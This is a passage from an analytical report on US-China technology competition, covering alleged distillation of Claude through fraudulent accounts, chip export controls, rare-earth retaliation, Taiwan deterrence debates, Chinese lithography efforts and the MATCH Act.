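Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. If those exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, they would have cost about $10 million in total, far less than a large cluster. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the FBI and the National Security Agency made similar accusations in September. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design. Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese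 papers, patents and official documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to bring cheap AI to factories, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Chip controls don't affect distillation, so its future depends mainly on the American companies whose models are being copied. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' detailed reasoning and try to detect extraction. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data lost by 90–99%. But Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A coding model must also show users the files it edits and the commands it runs, and a rival can learn from those without seeing any reasoning. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's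 and OpenAI's became harder to copy. Distillation will probably survive in a weaker form. It can help a developer catch up, but a model gains less from it as it approaches the ability of the model it learns from.

### Foreign data centres and delayed releases

Renting Nvidia chips abroad is the workaround most exposed to stricter controls, because the rule of November 2026 aims squarely at it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed insiders, describes the early effects:

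- Moonshot, which rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers, expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access abroad.
- Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to about the middle of 2027.
- Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, partly because of the new defences against distillation. The computing restrictions could delay it into 2027.

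Moonshot has been looking for servers in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It had also planned a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia but reportedly scrapped it. These are forecasts by anonymous people, and a company short of chips has reasons to exaggerate, since it can blame the shortage for a late model. But the forecasts are specific, and the paused subscriptions and late releases are public.

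US restrictions affect Chinese AI companies very unevenly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on training. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Jia Zijian, who runs an education company, said the effect on companies that only build applications has been minimal. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined measures a short-term "total lockdown" for the laboratories. His essay on their "darkest hour" circulated widely before it was taken down.

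The gap, as Raschka measures it, grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model. If nobody in China released one before July 2027, it would grow from three months to ten. Other Chinese companies will surely release something by then, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* already mentions estimates of a nine-month gap.

### Why Chinese developers give their models away

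Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, unlike most leading American ones. One possible reason is scarce compute. A company without enough chips to serve every customer can release its model's weights, and cloud companies abroad can then run the model on Nvidia chips that the company could not buy itself.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a link between American restrictions and this openness. They counted forks, the copies developers make of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, in the weeks around the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the activity they associated with China, and by 0.012 in the activity they associated with the United States. They compared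 this with projects unrelated to language models, to allow for general changes in each country's use of GitHub. They also found that Chinese papers on making AI cheaper to run increased relative to American ones after 2022.

The paper claims only an association, which is all its evidence supports. A rise of 0.143 is about one extra copy a week for every seven projects. The paper also had no data on where each developer lived, so it assigned activity up to hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records are, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and much of the American morning. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American factories, so it is an odd test of restrictions. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and a famous new open model would have led people to copy such projects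 regardless of US policy.

Chinese developers have reasons besides the chip controls to release open models. Beijing was promoting open-source software before the controls, as the authors acknowledge, and companies that trail the leader gain users by giving away what it sells. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, said "we honestly don't know why" about Chinese laboratories' motives, according to Big Technology. The controls probably reinforced a choice that Chinese companies already had good reasons to make.

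### What the gap cannot settle

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, but one estimate starts from compute. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation recovers about half of that, leaving roughly the six or seven months that most tests find. The gap between models can therefore understate how much the shortage of compute holds Chinese laboratories back. Chinese laboratories also gain from seeing what works elsewhere. Epoch AI notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release.

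But the controls caused only part of the American advantage in compute. American companies were already far outspending Chinese ones on data centres when Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800. The table shows how the answer changes with the advantage America would have had without controls. It uses the institute's estimate, which implies that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months, and assumes that Chinese developers always recover half the lead.

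| American advantage in compute without controls | Lead from compute alone | Remaining gap | Months the controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.6 months | 4.9 |
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 3.8 months | 2.7 |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 5.4 months | 1.1 |
| 16 times, as now | 13 months | 6.5 months | – |

On these assumptions, the controls have delayed China by between one and five months. The estimate is rough, because the institute had little evidence about distillation and the controls caused some of the 10-to-1 spending ratio of 2025. It also covers only the quality of the best model. If the controls cut China's compute to a third of what it would have been, its companies can serve about a third as many users with a given model, and copying a clever method does not reduce that loss.

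Anthropic, which gains from the controls as a competitor of the Chinese laboratories, credits them with defending the American lead in compute, while Nvidia, which loses sales because of them, says they mostly help Huawei. The next year should bring better evidence than either company can offer, since the November rule takes away compute that Chinese developers were using. The defences against distillation arrived in the same autumn, which will make the effects of the two hard to separate, but Chan's predictions could partly distinguish them. He expects the defences to slow the smaller updates between flagships first, because those depend on post-training, and the loss of foreign data centres to slow the flagships themselves, which need large training runs from scratch. If Moonshot keeps improving K3 on schedule while K4 slips, the shortage of chips will be the likelier cause.

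## Rare-earth controls and Taiwan: retaliation and the risk of war

Chip controls invite retaliation from China, which refines materials that American and allied factories depend on. In 2025 Beijing tightened its export controls on those materials, then relaxed them in exchange for the suspension of an American export rule. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, is a far graver risk. Some analysts think China's need for those chips helps deter it from attacking, and that cutting off its supply weakens that deterrent.

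### What China refines

Rare earths are 17 metals with such similar chemistry that refiners need a long series of chemical baths to separate them. Their most important use is in magnets. The strongest magnets contain neodymium, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them strong when they get hot. Motors in electric cars, guided missiles and the machines that position wafers in a fab use these magnets. Fabs also use rare earths in sputtering targets, which are discs bombarded with ions to knock off atoms that settle on the wafer as a thin film.

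Gallium and germanium are mostly by-products of refining aluminium and zinc. Chips made from gallium compounds can handle higher power and frequencies than silicon ones, which suits them to radar. Germanium is used in infrared lenses, optical fibre and satellites' solar cells. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and is the leading producer and exporter of germanium metal, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). For rare earths, a blog post, Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), puts China's share at 91% of refining and 94% of magnet production. A new mine elsewhere does little to reduce dependence on China if its ore still has to be refined there.

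### Controls and counter-controls

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | Requires export licences for gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 organisations | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announces tariffs on most of the world | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
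| September 2025 | Extends the Entity List to subsidiaries | – |
| October 2025 | – | Claims control over foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspends the October controls and the 2024 ban for about a year |
| November 2026 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends its suspensions to 10 and 27 January 2027 |

The rare-earth export licences that China began requiring in April 2025 hurt companies whose governments were not part of the dispute. *China tightens export controls on rare earths* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports longer approval times and delays at several European manufacturers.

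China's October rule, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), went much further. A foreign company would need Beijing's permission to ship certain magnets, sputtering targets and parts from one foreign country to another if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. A German firm selling an American one a $500 motor containing 60 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.12% of its value, would need a Chinese licence. The usual US threshold for foreign goods bound for China is 25%. A complete lithography machine probably contains too little rare earth to reach 0.1% of its price, but its spare motors could.

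Beijing modelled much of the rule on American export controls. Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* compares it with the American foreign direct product rule. Beijing would refuse licences, in principle, for foreign militaries and for listed buyers, including subsidiaries that a listed company half owns. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the subsidiaries clause mirrors an American rule that was then ten days old. Officials would decide case by case on sales for making logic chips at 14 nm and below or memory chips with at least 256 layers, and for AI research with potential military uses. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all make logic chips that advanced, so Chinese officials could have held up their purchases.

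China's commerce ministry called such controls common international practice, in answers published as SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025). American officials would find that hard to dispute after the October 2022 rule. But nobody knows whether foreign companies would have obeyed the clause on foreign-made goods, because Beijing suspended it before it was due to take effect on 1 December 2025.

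### What the United States gave up

Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China agreed to suspend the October controls worldwide, issue general licences for American users of rare earths and other minerals, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy soybeans. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspended both the subsidiaries rule and some measures against Chinese shipping for a year.

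The subsidiaries rule, which closed a gap in the Entity List, had been in force for six weeks when Washington suspended it. Squire Patton Boggs (2025) described the suspension as an exchange for China's restraint on rare earths and expected the rule to remain a negotiating tool. Because the rule was new, Washington may have given up little that it relied on. But suspending a security rule in exchange for minerals and soybeans makes it something to bargain with, whatever its original purpose. Washington had already lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025, weeks after imposing them. The terms on which it later let Nvidia sell the H200 also followed a meeting with Xi.

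The White House called China's general licences the "de facto removal" of every control imposed since 2023. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, disagrees. She told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026) that the ordinary licensing requirements remain, as does a separate ban on exports to American military users. Beijing therefore sells to civilian buyers, refuses American military users and can stop sales at any time, which is close to what Khan and Flynn wanted the allies to do with chips. This approach may have the same weakness, because buyers look for other suppliers after a scare. The American government is now urging its partners to find them.

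The US and Chinese suspensions were due to expire in November 2026, but on 9 November the two governments extended most of them to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no substantive reason, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), but the new date matches the end of the wider truce. The subsidiaries rule will return automatically then unless officials act again.

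The truce did not stop either government from adding new controls:

- In August 2026 Beijing tightened export controls on drones and their key components, began a security review of imported printers and put six American organisations on a countermeasure list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).
- On 15 November BIS released its rule on renting advanced chips abroad, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The ministry said it broke with the leaders' understanding and threatened countermeasures, in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).
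- On 30 November China put global export controls on certain advanced robots. American officials had just announced a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and warned that they could double it if talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced warm words but no major breakthrough. Five days later, despite its threat, Beijing extended the pause on its gallium and germanium ban to 27 January. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, had said that China should hold off on rare earths and work with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. Reimposing the controls would probably bring back the tariffs and the subsidiaries rule. China had used its minerals to get one American rule suspended, but this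 did not prevent the next one.

### How fast each side could replace the other

A car plant stops when it runs out of rare-earth magnets, but a data centre that can't buy new chips keeps running on the ones it has. Chinese rare-earth controls therefore do damage within weeks or months, once stocks run out, while American chip controls take years to work, as Chinese companies fall behind. This favours Beijing in a short dispute, and elected governments find long disputes hard to endure.

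Neither side can soon replace what the other supplies. Trump told reporters in November 2026 that the United States would "catch" China in rare earths within ten months, but Freedom Bunker reports that China is expected to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) says that credible assessments put a working Chinese EUV machine no earlier than 2030. Separating rare earths is old chemistry that other countries gave up largely because it was dirty and Chinese competitors were cheaper, whereas nobody outside ASML's network of suppliers has ever made a commercial EUV machine. A determined US government could probably solve its rare-earth problem with money, but it would have to keep paying after Beijing relaxed its controls, or cheap Chinese supplies could bankrupt the new refineries.

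### Nexperia

China also has leverage over some ordinary chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple components that cost a few cents each. A modern car contains hundreds of them. Wingtech had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the subsidiaries rule of September 2025 covered Nexperia. The day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, citing fears that its owner was moving technology and production out of Europe.

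Beijing responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's factories in China, where the company packaged most of its chips. Carmakers warned of stoppages, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico. Other firms make similar parts, but carmakers need months to test a replacement before using it. At Busan, China agreed to allow the exports again, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

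Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had pointed to this weakness three weeks after the October 2022 rule. His article *Chips and China* put the American share of capacity at nodes above 45 nm at only 9% in 2019, and China's at 23%. American chipmakers had sold or re-equipped their old fabs while TSMC kept its own running, so the main alternative to Chinese factories for basic chips is in Taiwan, which China claims.

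### The case that dependence keeps the peace

Thompson worried more about Taiwan. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*. Some of TSMC's production has since moved to Arizona, but in early 2026 those chips still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. A war would probably wreck the fabs. Thompson argues that China has a powerful reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs the fabs too. In 2022, he asked what use TSMC would be to China if China could not have its chips.

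By February 2025 he thought American policy had made the situation worse in two ways. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he wrote that China was learning to manage with SMIC and Huawei's Ascend chips, while the American AI industry depended completely on TSMC. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, written in January 2026, he argued that if AI ever promised the United States alone an unassailable military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading.

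His remedy is to sell China Nvidia's chips, let Huawei and other Chinese firms order from TSMC again, and ban sales of chipmaking tools to Chinese fabs. Khan and Flynn proposed the same plan, but they wanted dependence so that suppliers could set conditions, while he wants it so that China has something to lose. John Tamny, the editor of RealClearMarkets, makes a simpler version of the case in *Taiwan and TSMC Make the World Safer by the Day* (2026) and would keep the United States reliant on Taiwan as well.

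The political scientists Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten doubt that trade in general prevents wars. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its energy exports to Europe and then found other buyers. In their research, what mattered was whether countries traded goods they could not get elsewhere. They also think TSMC alone would be a poor deterrent, because an invader could hope to capture it. China is deterred because a captured fab would still need Dutch machines, German optics, Japanese chemicals and American software. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Pham and Scholten want narrow export controls with expiry dates, since broad controls push China to replace these suppliers.

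They concede that their conclusion depends on when war is likely. If the danger is spread over decades, preserving China's dependence is worth more than a temporary technological lead. Someone who expects an attack within a few years could reasonably prefer the lead.

### The case that chips matter little, or help the attacker

Christopher McCallion, writing for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (2022) that chips give China little reason either to invade or to hold back. He agrees that China could not run captured fabs. But he argues that Beijing sees unification as a fundamental national goal and would probably accept enormous losses for it, so if it were ready to risk war with the United States, the loss of chips would not deter it.

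The figures McCallion cites support his argument. An industry study estimated in 2021 that losing Taiwan's contract chipmakers for a year would cost the world's electronics companies $490 billion in revenue. If China bore half of that, it would lose a little over 1% of its yearly output. RAND, a research organisation, estimated in 2016 that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25% to 35%. The AI boom has made chips more valuable since then, but hardly by the twenty times needed to match the loss from such a war. Even so, the argument proves less than McCallion suggests. A small extra loss can still change a close decision, especially about a blockade, which Beijing might hope to carry out without fighting the United States.

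McCallion also notes that if chips do deter China, it will probably wait to attack until it can make its own. Selling it chips would delay that point only if the sales slowed China's chipmakers, and the H200 episode gave little sign that they would. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chips give China more to lose from an attack, but that it would almost certainly attack anyway if Taiwan formally declared independence.

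Supporters of denial see a greater danger in what China would do with the chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared selling the H200 to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The software that the PLA wants for finding American ships and submarines would be especially useful in a fight over Taiwan. Dependence on toolmakers is also a better deterrent than dependence on Nvidia, because chips stockpiled before a war would last through a year or two of it, while fabs would suffer much sooner from the loss of foreign engineers and spare parts.

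The same point weakens Thompson's fear of a strike on TSMC. Missiles could stop the production of new chips but would not destroy the ones already in data centres, and about three quarters of that computing power is in the United States. Destroying the fabs would preserve the American lead at first. It would help China only over several years, as SMIC kept producing while the West rebuilt. According to the industry study, rebuilding would take at least three years and $350 billion.

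### Which claims evidence could test

The technical claims are the easiest to test against evidence. Engineers can estimate how long a fab would run without foreign service, and Fujian Jinhua's collapse suggests that a new fab would not last long. Procurement records can show whether the PLA gets the chips that civilian companies buy, but not how much those chips help the PLA.

China's conduct towards Taiwan is a rougher test of Thompson's theory, which predicts that military pressure will grow as China loses access to TSMC. The timing of China's largest exercises fits political events better than it fits lost access to TSMC. The August 2022 exercises came two months before the October rule, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Later exercises came after Taiwan's president met American politicians in 2023 and after her successor was inaugurated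 in 2024. But exercises are a poor guide to whether a government will go to war, which is the decision Thompson's claim is about and one that Beijing may never have to make.

Pham and Scholten's evidence comes from past trade and conflict, but no two past rivals depended on a single island for a product like advanced chips. Only records of Chinese leaders' private deliberations could show how much weight they give to chips. Heavy stockpiling of spare parts or memory is not a reliable substitute for such records, because any Chinese company that expects another American export rule also has reason to stockpile.

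## Home-made lithography machines and the MATCH Act

Chinese fabs need engineers and spare parts from foreign toolmakers, which gives the allies their strongest leverage over China until Chinese firms can build the tools themselves. Khan and Flynn expected in 2020 that this would take too long to matter. China has since bought very large numbers of foreign machines and spent heavily on developing its own. As of December 2026, Congress is close to ordering much of the tool ban that Khan and Flynn proposed.

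### Buying ahead of the controls

The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. In 2023 it began requiring licences for the company's best immersion DUV machines, and Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Both governments announced their plans months before the rules took effect, which gave Chinese fabs time to buy. Chinese firms accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, which opposes a wider ban. It cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340.

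China spent a record $49.5 billion on fab equipment in 2024, according to figures from the industry association SEMI cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Some of that money went into ordinary chips, since China makes about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the pro-Trump newsletter amuse on X, cites a congressional investigation which found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold Chinese state-owned firms $9.5 billion of equipment in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024. The increase came in the two years after Washington's first broad controls on chipmaking tools.

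In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from Washington. Chinese chipmakers still buy many of the less advanced DUV machines, according to Potkin's Reuters report *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*.

The Dutch and Japanese controls also leave a large gap in servicing. Since October 2022 Washington has barred Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from maintaining machines in China's advanced fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still maintain theirs, even models they may no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Both companies station engineers at the fabs full time to calibrate machines and replace worn parts.

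### What Chinese toolmakers can build

Khan and Flynn put Chinese firms' share of the world tool market at about 2%. By 2025 Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, ranked fifth in the world by sales, ahead of KLA. China's semiconductor industry association says fabs there bought 35% of their equipment from domestic firms that year, up from about 10% three years earlier. The brokerage Bernstein puts the share for 2026 lower, at a little over a quarter. The share varies widely by type of machine. Chinese firms supply more than 40% of the equipment for etching and for depositing thin films, but only 18% of lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging.

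Industry leaders are less positive than these figures might suggest. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. Beijing had already begun consolidating lithography. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, has absorbed teams from SMEE, the country's oldest maker of lithography machines, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei.

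Aishengna began producing immersion DUV machines in 2026, a source told Potkin. It reportedly plans to make about five this year and 20 in 2027, and the first ones are due at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing. The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure, so a fab could use it to reach 7 nm by repeated patterning, as SMIC does with ASML's machines. Many of its parts come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware reports that late deliveries have limited this year's output.

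| | China | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | About 5 in 2026, 20 planned for 2027 | About 130 in a typical year |
| Immersion technology | Comparable to an ASML model of 2008, according to the Financial Times | 330 wafers an hour, with layers aligned to within 2.5 nm |
| EUV light source | 15 watts from a start-up, about 100 watts from a university group | 250-watt class since 2018–19, now about 600 watts |
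| EUV machines that have printed a wafer | None known | In mass production |

Analysts at JP Morgan said that making a few immersion machines is very different from making ones fit for high-volume production. China's record justifies caution, since no fab has deployed the 28 nm immersion machine that SMEE announced in 2023, and the company's most advanced shipping scanner is a 90 nm-class model.

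### From a light source to a production machine

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source that it says produces more than 15 watts. The source was switched off, so the only evidence for its output is the company's word. Like ASML's, it fires a laser at tiny droplets of molten metal, which turn into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that Langdao seems to have measured the power at the plasma. ASML measures it after a mirror has collected the light and focused it into the scanner, by which point much less remains.

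A scanner then loses most of the light it receives. Glass absorbs EUV, so the scanner has to steer the light with mirrors, and even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it. After ten mirrors and the reflective mask that carries the pattern, about 2% of the light (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer, or about 5 watts from a 250-watt source. If the photoresist needs 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a 300 mm wafer needs about 21 joules, or four seconds of exposure at 5 watts. If a third of Langdao's 15 watts entered the scanner, only 0.1 watts would reach the wafer, and the exposure would take three and a half minutes. With 15 seconds per wafer for loading and positioning, the machine with the 250-watt source would print about 190 wafers an hour and the one with Langdao's source 16.

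Raising the power is difficult because the machine has to hit more droplets with a stronger laser while protecting the collecting mirror from debris. The source in ASML's early machines delivered 11 watts in 2012, and 250-watt sources reached commercial production in 2018–19. Langdao hopes to commercialise its technology in three to five years. Langdao and other Chinese teams can learn from ASML's experience. Lin Nan, who leads a rival project, worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021. His source converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, compared with roughly 5.5% for commercial use.

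A scanner needs more than a powerful light source. Its mirrors must be smooth to a fraction of an atom's width, or they scatter the light and blur the pattern. The stages that carry the mask and wafer have to move together at high speed and stop in exactly the right place. SMEE's most recent government contract, for a coarser type of DUV scanner, specifies alignment to within 15 nm. An error that large would ruin the lowest wiring layer of Huawei's Kirin 9030, where lines repeat every 32.5 nm and cuts must land on the right wire.

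A production machine has to print the same pattern every few seconds for years, while a prototype only has to print it well once. Langdao says its source can run for more than 100 hours without stopping, which is impressive for a prototype, but a fab needs its scanners to work for most of the roughly 730 hours in a month. A machine that meets its specifications half the time doubles the fab's cost per wafer, and one that drifts out of alignment can spoil hundreds of wafers before inspectors notice.

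China's most advanced reported EUV prototype is in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the machine could generate EUV light but had not printed a wafer, and in 2026 Tom's Hardware still listed the first wafer as a future milestone. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, which Huawei coordinates. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. According to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), experts doubt China can develop a commercially viable machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

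Khan predicted in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine, so 2031 at the earliest. Nothing reported so far contradicts him. Making a few chips with the Shenzhen machine in 2030 would be a great achievement, but a fab would still need a machine it could run all day. His other forecast, that China would need foreign tools until at least 2029, also looks likely to hold for lithography. It is less likely to hold for etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are at or near the level needed for advanced chips.

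### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would make allies' controls on chipmaking tools match America's. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 and in the Senate the same month. The US government would first ask allied governments to adopt its controls. If they missed a deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their companies.

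| | U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced | U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| New machines barred from all of China | Every immersion DUV machine, plus cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools and tools for making holes through memory dies | Immersion DUV machines stay; the text no longer names the others |
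| Chipmakers under near-total restrictions | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, at sites Washington already restricts; other fabs that make advanced chips |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences for new equipment | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing existing machines at restricted sites | Denied | Licence needed |

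Pressure from allies and toolmakers caused the changes, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised bill 36 to 8 on 22 April. Both House texts exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China, one of the options that Khan and Flynn suggested. They also treat Chinese toolmakers as restricted sites, so suppliers would need a licence to send them parts.

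The MATCH Act's sponsors want to bar "chokepoint" equipment, which they define as equipment that China does not make in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. This is close to Khan's 2021 advice to restrict only what China cannot make. Aishengna's five machines a year would fall far short of that standard. Chinese etching tools may soon meet it, and officials could then drop some foreign etching tools from the list at an annual review.

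The bill has moved quickly since Nvidia's scandal. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add it to the annual defence bill. Eastland says his was the last approval the negotiators needed, and she expected them to release the text within days. She says the version they settled on requires toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines, whereas the Senate's original bill would have banned servicing them. Reports differ on whether allies would get 150 days or eight months. The defence bill still has to pass, and the House approved its own version by only 216 votes to 212 in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026).

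### A ban on sales and a ban on servicing

The two halves of the Act would affect different chips. An immersion machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 146,000 exposures a month. If a 7 nm-class wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, one machine can process about 3,650 wafers a month, and 28 machines could process the 100,000 a month that Beijing reportedly wants within two years. China already has more than ten times that many DUV machines. Some are too old for the finest layers, and many are being used to make ordinary chips, but Beijing could probably switch enough of them to making AI chips.

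A ban on new machines would therefore hurt ordinary chipmaking first. Hindustan Times argues that China could not expand production of the 28 nm chips used in cars and household electronics, and that older memory chips would also become scarcer just as buyers hope new Chinese supply will lower prices. The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to spare equipment for these older chips. Banning a type of machine makes that hard, because the same immersion scanner can print a car chip or, with repeated patterning, an AI chip.

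The servicing rule matters more for AI chips. ChinaTalk cites experts who think that all the advanced tools in Chinese fabs would stop working within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron left. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers who maintain the machines are local Chinese hires, and the fabs could hire them to do the same work at higher pay. Parts are a bigger problem. A DUV machine regularly needs new lasers, which come from the ASML subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, and it is unclear whether the Act would stop those companies from supplying them directly. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might fill some of the gap, and Chinese fabs already keep older ASML machines running with unofficial parts.

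SMIC's progress without American toolmakers supports ChinaTalk's doubts. They stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, but SMIC had a 7 nm phone chip on sale within eleven months and has expanded since. The memory maker Fujian Jinhua did fail when its suppliers left, but it had not finished installing its machines. However, SMIC still had ASML's engineers to maintain its lithography machines, which would be the hardest to maintain without help. Nobody knows how long those machines would last without ASML's support.

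Requiring a licence for servicing may suit the reliance strategy better than banning it. Officials could let ASML maintain machines in a fab that makes car chips and refuse a fab that makes Ascend dies. The first fab would then risk losing its servicing if it switched to military work, and ASML's engineers would be well placed to notice the switch. If ASML withdrew completely, officials could no longer use that threat. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography expert quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks the abandoned machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn how they work.

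### Whether a ban would create ASML's rival

Supporters of the Act say each foreign machine helps China build the industry that will end its need for foreign chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without these tools China "can't make their own chips", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Khan, who co-wrote the 2020 proposal, has endorsed the bill. He thinks it would "decisively close" gaps that could make the tool controls ineffective in the long term, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes on the same page that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest.

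ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML would lose sales under the Act, but the argument is still serious. A new lithography machine has faults that appear only after it has printed thousands of wafers, so Chinese toolmakers need fabs to give them the help that CSET identified. If SMIC cannot buy from ASML, it has to give Aishengna that help.

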